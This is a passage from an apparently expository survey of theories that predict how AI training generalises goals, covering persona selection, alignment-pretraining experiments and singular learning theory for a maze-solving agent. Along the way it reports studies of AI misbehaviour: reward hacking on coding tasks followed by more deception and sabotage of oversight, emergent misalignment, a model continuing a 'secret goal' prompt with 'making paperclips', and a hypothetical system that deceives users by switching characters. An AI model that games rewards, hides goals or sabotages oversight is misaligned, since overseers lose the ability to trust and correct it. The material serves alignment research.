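A reward function assigns a value to each state separately, so a high value for sabotaged code in one state implies nothing about the value of a threat in another. But in text, sabotage and threats are connected, because people who sabotage code without being asked tend to have other bad intentions. The code alone also can't show the intention behind it, since a teacher's example of insecure code may be identical to a saboteur's.

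Formal models can include a prior over reward functions under which the values of sabotage and of threats tend to go together. The table of three characters is a small example of such a prior. But predictions of what the trained network will do then depend mostly on the prior, which an analyst has to estimate from the pretraining text because the environment and the training reward contain no information about it.

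### Choosing among characters

In an essay for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah base an account of AI assistants on this idea. A model that predicts text well has to predict what people and fictional characters will do, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many *personas*. Post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. They recommend predicting how a training example will generalise by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character.

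The paper cites earlier versions of this idea and gives two reasons why training would reuse a character instead of building a new agent. First, a model that can simulate many people with different goals can already pursue almost any of those goals. Second, post-training mostly rewards the kind of conversation that a helpful person might have. Reusing a character would therefore change the model less than building a new agent. The paper compares this to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of the same bones.

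Marks and colleagues also cite cases where text about an assistant changed how the assistant behaved. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although the training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training rewarded this goal. The model probably drew on stories about AI takeover, in which paperclips are a stock example.

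On this account, it makes sense to ask what goal the Assistant has, but the answer might not describe the whole system. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, but the system still deceives the user. An observer who correctly identified both characters' goals would miss this deception.

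### Varying the pretraining text

If pretraining supplies the prior, changing the text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each read about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the versions differed only in what the text contained about AI:

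- one read ordinary web text;
- one read text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI;
- one read ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems misbehave in high-stakes situations;
- one read ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which they behave well.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one. They had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to test generalisation.

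| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matched scenarios | Harmful choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that no document had covered. The bad stories made little difference, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many like them.

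All four models then had the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The pretraining text still affected their behavior afterward. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model pretrained on good stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

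The simple prior doesn't explain the results for the model pretrained on extra stories of misbehaving AI. Before post-training, it was the most misaligned of the four on the matched scenarios, but afterwards it did better than the model pretrained on ordinary text. If post-training only multiplied each character's weight by its fit to the new data, a higher starting weight for bad characters would have led to a higher final weight. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories may have given the model a clearer representation of bad conduct, which later training could target more easily. The first parameter example is consistent with this, since a stronger signal is easier to use in either direction.

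The timing of the good stories also made only a small difference. One model read them only in a final stage of pretraining, about 1% of the total, and saw about a tenth as many as a model that read them throughout. After post-training, the first model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the second.

These models were small, and each question offered two actions in a single exchange, so a model that chose well in the test could still act badly on a long task. Pretraining was expensive, so each version was run only once. Tice and colleagues also found that the good stories, despite giving a model a better starting character, didn't protect it against emergent misalignment, where narrow training points to a bad character, at least at this scale.

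### Does the account explain only after the fact?

Once we know that insecure code leads to threats, we can easily explain it by saying that a person who would sabotage code might also threaten people. We could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that most insecure code comes from honest beginners. One of Tan and colleagues' set-ups shows how flexible such explanations are. They fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. They suggest that the model perceived malice in these answers. The success of the "malicious, evil" prompt in this case supports their explanation, but few people would have predicted the misalignment.

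Marks and colleagues also offer explanations for behaviour that doesn't look like any character's. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that 3 + 5 is 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then apologised, they attributed this to a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. Strings of near-nonsense can make models comply with harmful requests, which Marks and colleagues attribute to faults in the simulation. Both explanations may be right, but if every odd result is explained as a failure to simulate a character, no such result could be evidence against their view that models simulate characters.

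The objection applies less to experiments that use a measurement made before training to predict its effects. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, proposed that a default character influences a model's behaviour in every context, and that behaviour trained under a prompt that evokes something close to this default will spread further. They fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including reward hacking and mentioning goblins, using each of 15 system prompts separately, which gave 120 models in total. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. After training, they measured how *narrow* the habit was, meaning its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

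Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower habits. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so distance predicted narrowness loosely, accounting for roughly half the variation in the first model and a third in the second.

Zhao and colleagues then used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. This cut the distance between the two from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and habits the model later learned under the playful prompt spread much further. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points and that of reward hacking from 18.5 to about zero, though that of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the model to match other characters under the playful prompt, which moved its responses only part of the way to the default, usually had a smaller effect.

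These results support the idea that a shared default governs how far a habit spreads. They don't show that this default is a character in Marks and colleagues' sense, with beliefs and intentions. Zhao and colleagues measured a direction in the network's activity, and any learner with a component shared across all contexts might behave similarly.

### Whether long reinforcement learning overrides the prior

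A second objection is that prior and fit are multiplied, so if two hypotheses fit the new data unequally, enough data will overcome any prior that gives some weight to both. Reinforcement learning can also produce capable agents without pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite the systems that learned chess and Go from random weights by playing against themselves, whose skill can't have come from any character in a text. They expect that much longer post-training could build this kind of agency in language models. They had no impression that their account became a worse guide during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but they offer this only as a judgement.

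In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter compares it with the AI 2027 scenario, in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining and distorts the model's existing character. A distorted character would be harder to predict from the pretraining text than a selected one, because it might not resemble anyone in that text.

Experiments give mixed results on whether reward hacking leads to broad misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it did, but they had also trained their models on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that, with reinforcement learning alone, a model learned context-dependent hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues likewise found no broad misalignment after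 reward hacking on real coding tasks, though deception and sabotage of oversight increased. A model that exploits any grader it encounters but is otherwise unchanged looks more like it has learned a strategy than taken on a malicious character.

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning of this kind, so their results don't establish how long the influence of pretraining lasts. To find out, researchers could put the same four models through reinforcement learning on long tasks and repeat the scenarios at intervals. If the gap between the model pretrained on good stories and the one pretrained on ordinary text closed as training went on, the prior would matter mainly at the start. Researchers would also need to check whether the two models had become equally good or equally bad.

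## Theories that model the learning process

The formal models of the mouse take in an environment and a reward, and return every goal that fits the training record. A theory that predicts what one particular network will do in a new maze must also take in the network's architecture, starting weights, training data and the order of its training stages. It should output a probability for each way the network might behave in situations that training didn't cover.

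*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, poses a very small version of this task. The game is CoinRun in one dimension, so a policy can only go left or right. A network with one hidden layer learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play. The coin is always at the right-hand end, except in a small fraction of training episodes where it is placed at random. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows "move right" instead of "get the coin" where the two goals conflict. The answer should depend on the fraction of random episodes, the network's width and the way the game is encoded as numbers.

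For linear policies, a theorem shows that the encoding determines which goal the network follows, regardless of the starting weights. Very wide networks behave the same way under certain conditions. For networks of finite width, nobody knows what determines the goal, even when the hidden layer has two units and the coin never moves.

### Volume as a measure of simplicity

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner keeps a weight on every possible setting of a network's parameters instead of choosing one. After each example, it shifts weight towards the settings that predicted the example well.

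Let $K(w)$ be the average shortfall in prediction for the setting $w$, which is 0 for a perfect setting. After $n$ examples, the learner has multiplied the starting weight of $w$ by roughly $e^{-nK(w)}$. Settings with $K$ far above $1/n$ lose nearly all their weight, and settings with $K$ far below $1/n$ lose hardly any. The total weight around a perfect setting is therefore roughly the volume of nearby settings with $K\le 1/n$, so we need to know how quickly this volume shrinks as $n$ grows.

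With one parameter and $K=w^2$, the settings with $K\le\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With two parameters and $K=a^2+b^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. In general, if each of $d$ parameters matters separately, their volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$.

Neural networks differ from this because many settings compute the same function. Levine uses the example $K=a^2b^2$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Something similar happens in a network when one weight multiplies another: if $b$ is zero, $a$ can take any value without changing the output. The perfect settings now form a cross, made of the two axes, and the settings with $K\le\varepsilon$ cover an area of

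$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, good settings cover 5.6% of the square in the second example, while the disc in the first covers only 0.008%. Good settings are about 700 times as common in the second example, even though both have two parameters.

The volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is called the *learning coefficient*. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the cross. The *local learning coefficient* is the same exponent measured around one particular solution. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost as well, so the solution depends on few precisely set parameters. In this theory, such a solution is simple, however many parameters the network has.

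The *free energy* of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so lower free energy means more weight. Setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ gives a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, which contributes $\lambda\log n$ (natural logarithms throughout). If even the best setting in the region has a loss of $L$, every setting there also loses a factor of $e^{-nL}$, which contributes $nL$. To leading order,

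$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula and showed that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is about $\lambda/n$. That result covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, but goal misgeneralization happens on examples from a different distribution.

### From predictions to regret

Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to predict, only scores. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, therefore replace the prediction shortfall with regret. After $n$ episodes, the weight of a parameter setting $w$ is proportional to

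$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior, meaning the weighting before any episode, and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret of the policy that $w$ produces. They take the exponential from a principle in control theory that treats a costlier outcome as exponentially less probable.

Earlier versions of the policy may have generated the episodes used to estimate $G_n$, so the episodes have to be reweighted for the policy being evaluated. Suppose an old mouse turned left at a junction half the time, and a candidate mouse would do so 90% of the time. An episode in which the old mouse turned left counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much when estimating the candidate's regret. The probabilities that depend only on the maze cancel out of this ratio, so the estimate doesn't require them.

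Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy near a solution $w_0$ is

$$F_n=nG_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in a maze where every move has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail in a game of chance, where a lucky player can earn more than the best expected return. Around solutions that are only locally best, the theorem also needs a condition on how much the regret estimates vary. Elliott and colleagues prove that this condition holds at the overall best solutions, but not in general at the others. The theory needs those other solutions to explain learning in stages, because a mouse stops at worse policies on its way to the best one.

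### When the better policy takes over

Suppose two policies compete. The simple one has more regret, by $\delta G$, and the better one has a higher learning coefficient, by $\delta\lambda$. Subtracting the two free energies gives

$$F_{\text{simple}}-F_{\text{better}}=n\,\delta G-\delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

While this is negative, the simple policy has more weight. The term with $n$ grows faster than the term with $\log n$, so the better policy eventually wins. They are level at the number of episodes $n^*$ where

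$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

With a complexity difference of 20 and a regret difference of 0.01, the ratio is 2,000 and $n^*$ is about 19,800 episodes. (The equation has another solution just above $n=1$, but it can be ignored because the formula holds only for large $n$.) The change is abrupt, with the odds going from about 90 to 1 for the simple policy 500 episodes before $n^*$ to about 90 to 1 for the better policy 500 episodes after it.

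A regret difference of 0.01 is what a corner-seeking mouse would have if the cheese were away from the corner in 1% of levels and the mouse lost the entire return of 1 in each. Halving the share of such levels to 0.5% moves the switch point to about 42,600 episodes, so rarer evidence costs slightly more than proportionally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented imperfect training with a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the Bayesian theory, the tolerance is a quantity one can calculate: the simple policy survives as long as

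$$\delta G<\frac{\delta\lambda\,\log n}{n}.$$

For a complexity difference of 20, this limit is 0.0023 after 100,000 episodes and 0.00028 after a million. A proxy goal thus survives longer if it is much simpler than the intended goal. The tolerance in the possibility theorem doesn't reflect this effect.

If the training data never separate the proxy from the intended goal, $\delta G$ is zero. The difference in free energy is then $-\delta\lambda\log n$, and the simpler policy has the lower free energy at every $n$ for which the formula is a good approximation. More data of the same kind widens the gap. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues implies that training may produce either goal in this case, and the theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour the simpler one.

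However, "simpler" has a narrower meaning here than in conversation. The coefficient measures how much training regret rises when the parameters change. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a change that ruins the mouse's behaviour only in other mazes doesn't raise training regret, so it doesn't affect the coefficient. We therefore can't tell which goal the theory favours by asking whether "go to the corner" is a simpler idea than "go to the cheese". Levine also notes that nothing in the theory implies the favoured solution will be the intended one.

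### A mouse that learns in three stages

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse in a simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner game. The mouse is a network with 15 convolutional layers that learns by REINFORCE. The grid has 11 × 11 open squares and no inner walls. In the main setting, the cheese is at a random square in 60% of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. Distinguishing levels are therefore far more common than in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the mouse usually learns to seek the cheese. Elliott and colleagues studied the route it takes to get there.

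Because the game has only 14,520 states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret of each policy exactly. They sorted policies into phases by how far the mouse's move probabilities were from those of a few ideal policies. To estimate the learning coefficient, they added random noise to the parameters, used a pull towards the trained values to keep them nearby, and measured how much the regret rose.

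| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated coefficient, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) |
| Middle | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if one exists | 126.2 (47.0) |
| Late | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) |

The averages come from 25 runs that differed only in random seed. All three phases appeared in 23 of them. Elliott and colleagues predicted from the theory that regret would stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the coefficient would rise at each drop. Both predictions held. The rise in complexity is the more informative result, because other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages.

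Growth in the network's weights doesn't explain it, because their total size increased steadily throughout training, not in steps. The coefficient also wasn't simply regret on another scale, since the three phases did not lie on a straight line when Elliott and colleagues compared the two quantities ($p\approx 10^{-4}$).

In the middle phase, the mouse pursues a proxy goal. If training stopped then, at about 2,000 updates in the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse would head for the corner and miss any cheese that wasn't on a shortest path to it. Further training removed the proxy in this game because the data contained plenty of evidence against it.

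Elliott and colleagues chose the main setting because it gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. They also trained 14 or 15 mice in each of twelve settings, varying the share of random cheese and the discount factor. Some mice skipped the middle phase, including all the mice in two of the settings. This fits the theory, under which a policy may be favoured only briefly or never.

#### Does the switch point predict the timing?

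Elliott and colleagues claimed only qualitative agreement and did not test $n^*$, but their published numbers allow a rough check. They used a linear regression to estimate how many updates it takes to move from the early phase to the middle one, given the share of random cheese and a measure of the discount factor. In the main setting, the regression gives about 990 updates. Each update used 9,600 mazes running in parallel, so the mouse had seen at least nine million episodes by then.

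The complexity difference between the two phases is 97.8. An early-phase mouse wastes moves pushing against walls and walks past most of the cheese it could reach, so the regret difference is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.01. Even at 0.01, $n^*$ is only about 114,000 episodes, or 12 updates. The actual transition took about 80 times as long.

The slope of the fitted line is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues argue that random cheese gives the mouse more reason to leave the early phase, so a larger regret difference should make the switch happen sooner. But on their line, each additional 10 percentage points of random cheese delays the switch by about 69 updates. The discount factor does have the expected effect. A mouse that discounts later rewards more heavily has more to gain from a short path, and it leaves the early phase sooner.

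The complexity estimates are another source of error. The estimator multiplies the average rise in regret by a constant, which Elliott and colleagues set to 1,000. A coefficient of 328.7 therefore means the noisy copies averaged 0.33 more regret than the trained policy, in a game where the highest possible return is 1. The copies are much worse than the original, so the estimates are better suited to ranking phases than to calculating when they occur.

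The predicted switch point also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles $\delta G$ and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, which moves the switch point in the first worked example from 19,800 episodes to about 9,100. But doubling the rewards never changes which policy is best, and it would hardly affect the actual training, because Elliott and colleagues used Adam, an update rule that largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. The predicted order of the phases therefore deserves more weight than the predicted timing.

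### Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner compares all parameter settings at once. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting in small steps, so it can stay with a bad policy long after a better one elsewhere in parameter space has more posterior weight. This may explain why the mouse took so much longer than the formula implies. Elliott and colleagues and Levine regard the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as an open problem.

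*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the standard argument that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, approximates sampling from a Bayesian weighting. The argument requires small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise that changes little from one parameter setting to the next. As the noise goes to zero, the learner becomes deterministic gradient descent.

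*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that a model's long-run prediction can depend on whether time is taken to infinity before or after the noise is removed. Given unlimited time, a learner with a little noise can escape from any resting place and end up wherever the weighting is greatest, while a learner with no noise may stay forever where it first came to rest. Real training has some noise and a limited budget, so neither limit describes it.

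Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, provides a possible link for the case where the regret difference is zero. Larsson studies how noise moves a learner that already fits its data perfectly among other settings that also fit perfectly. With a very small learning rate, this motion should be strongly biased towards settings with a lower local learning coefficient.

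His two-parameter example shows how. The loss is $x_1^4x_2^2$, so the settings with zero loss form a cross. The coefficient is ½ on the arm where $x_2=0$ and ¼ on the arm where $x_1=0$. A learner that starts on the arm with the higher coefficient drifts towards the crossing with increasing force, moves onto the other arm and never returns. The pull comes from the difference in how much near-zero-loss space surrounds each arm, since the data favour neither.

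Larsson derives this example by a heuristic argument. His theorems identify the likely limiting motion on each part of the set of perfect settings but do not prove that the learner converges to it. They assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss function is smooth enough to have a convergent power series everywhere. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, don't meet the smoothness condition. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues also requires this condition, so strictly it doesn't cover the mouse they trained, whose network uses ReLU units.

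One observation from the mouse experiment fits Larsson's picture. In every run, the estimated coefficient declined gradually within the late phase, although the policy barely changed. Training seems to have moved towards simpler ways of computing the same behaviour. It is harder to say whether training would also move from one goal to a simpler one that fits equally well. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the middle and late policies both have zero regret. These estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, so they don't establish which of the two goals is simpler in the case where simplicity would decide between them.

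#### A case with an exact answer

For one kind of network, mathematicians can follow gradient descent step by step. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together, with nothing nonlinear between them. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently. If $s$ is the strength of a pattern and $a$ is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, then

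$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Starting from $a=0.001$, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned after about 3.5$\tau$, and a pattern of strength 0.5 after about 6.2$\tau$. The training error falls in steps, strongest pattern first. A developer who stops at 5$\tau$ gets a network that has learned about 96% of the stronger pattern and only about 23% of the weaker one.

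Levine asks whether the learning coefficient rises as the error falls in this network, as it did for the mouse. The question is hard to state precisely because the coefficient is defined at a local minimum, while the plateaus here are near saddle points, where the error still decreases in some directions. The mouse's early and middle phases may have the same problem, since training eventually moved past them.

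### Order and starting weights

The formal models also leave out some inputs, including the order of training episodes. The Bayesian weighting depends on the total estimated regret over all episodes, which is the same in any order. If a developer shuffled a fixed set of recorded episodes, keeping each with the policy that generated it, the theory would predict the same result. Order can matter only by changing which episodes are collected, as when a mouse that avoids the right-hand room never collects evidence from it.

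This makes the theory similar to the version of latent policy gradients that trains on all stages at once, which predicted the preferences of Brown and Young's agents nearly as well as the version that trains on the stages in the correct order. The theory would still be wrong about individual agents whose two goals shared a feature. It would also be wrong about a long final stage that punished an earlier habit, if the network unlearned the habit faster than the combined total implied. A Bayesian learner weights early and late episodes equally, but each gradient descent update responds only to the current batch.

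The prior $\varphi$ represents the starting weights and would also represent the effect of pretraining. It adds only a constant to the free energy, while the regret term grows with $n$ and the complexity term with $\log n$. If pretraining made the simple policy's region a billion times as probable at the start, the switch point in the worked example would move from about 19,800 episodes to about 22,100, a delay of 12%.

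The prior matters more when the regret difference is zero, because it then has to outweigh only the difference in complexity. Pretraining would have to favour the more complex goal by a factor of at least $n^{\delta\lambda}$ for that goal to remain more probable after $n$ episodes. After 20,000 episodes, this factor is 20,000 for a complexity difference of 1 and about $10^{86}$ for a difference of 20. Whether pretraining can protect an intended goal that is more complex than its proxy therefore depends almost entirely on the size of this difference, which nobody has measured for any goal in a language model.

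Evidence from language models suggests that the constant term is not negligible in practice. Tice and colleagues found that changing about 1% of the pretraining text still had a large effect after millions of post-training examples. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the prior can be important when $n$ is small, and that changing it can delay a transition or remove it. They may have cases like fine-tuning in mind, since fine-tuning starts from highly informative weights and usually moves only a short distance from them.

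Developers can also change the complexity term directly. Freezing some layers removes directions in which the parameters could move, which may change the coefficient of each solution. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a narrow habit spread further when only the first layers could learn, which might be an effect of this kind. Measuring the coefficients with each set of layers frozen would test this directly.

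### Comparing the candidate theories

Latent policy gradients, causal models of agents and the account of personas each include something that singular learning theory lacks, and vice versa.

| Theory | Takes in | Predicts | Tested on | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Architecture, regret function, number of episodes, prior | Which policy is favoured at each amount of training | One grid game and one network design, with 25 runs in the main setting | Transitions that lower regret and complexity together, or networks that settle on the more complex of two equally good policies |
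| Latent policy gradients | Features of the goal in each stage, in order, and 57 fitted numbers | How often an agent chooses one object over another | 298 maze agents with one network design and one algorithm | Large errors for other networks or longer sequences of stages, even after refitting |
| Causal models | A graph of causes and effects, and the agent's performance across situations | What a capable agent must know, and which goals it could have | Mathematical proof | Capable agents that satisfy the assumptions only roughly and lack the predicted knowledge |
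| Personas | Pretraining text, and training examples with their prompts | Which kind of character the model will come to resemble | Commercial language models, and models with 6.9 billion parameters | Characters named before training that repeatedly fail to match the result |

Latent policy gradients make the most precise forecasts of behaviour in new situations, but Brown and Young first had to fit the method's table of numbers to agents they had already trained. The table implies how similar any two objects are, and training an agent to pursue one object raises the value of another in proportion to their similarity. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to the convolutional networks they used. A different kind of network would need a new table. Brown and Young also had to choose the features in advance, which is easy for red crosses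 and much harder for honesty or loyalty. The current version can't handle a goal whose value is not the sum of its parts.

Singular learning theory doesn't need a list of features, because the coefficient is determined by the network and its regret. A developer could in principle calculate it before training, but Elliott and colleagues estimated it at parameter settings that training had already reached. Each estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, while an entire training run took about three hours on a slightly older one. For now, the theory is better at explaining the phases of a finished run than at forecasting those of the next one.

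Friedl and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent must have learned its environment's true causal structure if it remains capable when that environment changes. A mouse that can reach the cheese however the walls change must know something accurate about walls. But, as Friedl and colleagues point out, the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. A mouse that could reach the corner in every maze would need the same knowledge of walls, so the theorem can't predict which goal training will produce. MacDermott and colleagues' causal measure of goal-directedness can't predict this either, because it starts from a finished policy.

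Of the four accounts, only the persona account has much evidence from language models. It is also the least exact, because someone has to judge which character would have given the training answers, and two careful people may disagree. An experimenter could make the account easier to refute by writing down the expected character for each of many data sets, then fine-tuning a model on each and counting how often the expectation was correct.

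Singular learning theory and the persona account could in principle be parts of one theory, in which pretraining text determines the prior and the network's geometry determines how much evidence it takes to overcome that prior. No one has yet combined them. Doing so would require estimating each character's prior probability and its complexity as the network represents it. Levine's one-dimensional coin task is a more realistic place to start, because a researcher can train thousands of tiny networks on it, count how many run to the right, and compare the count with each theory's prediction.
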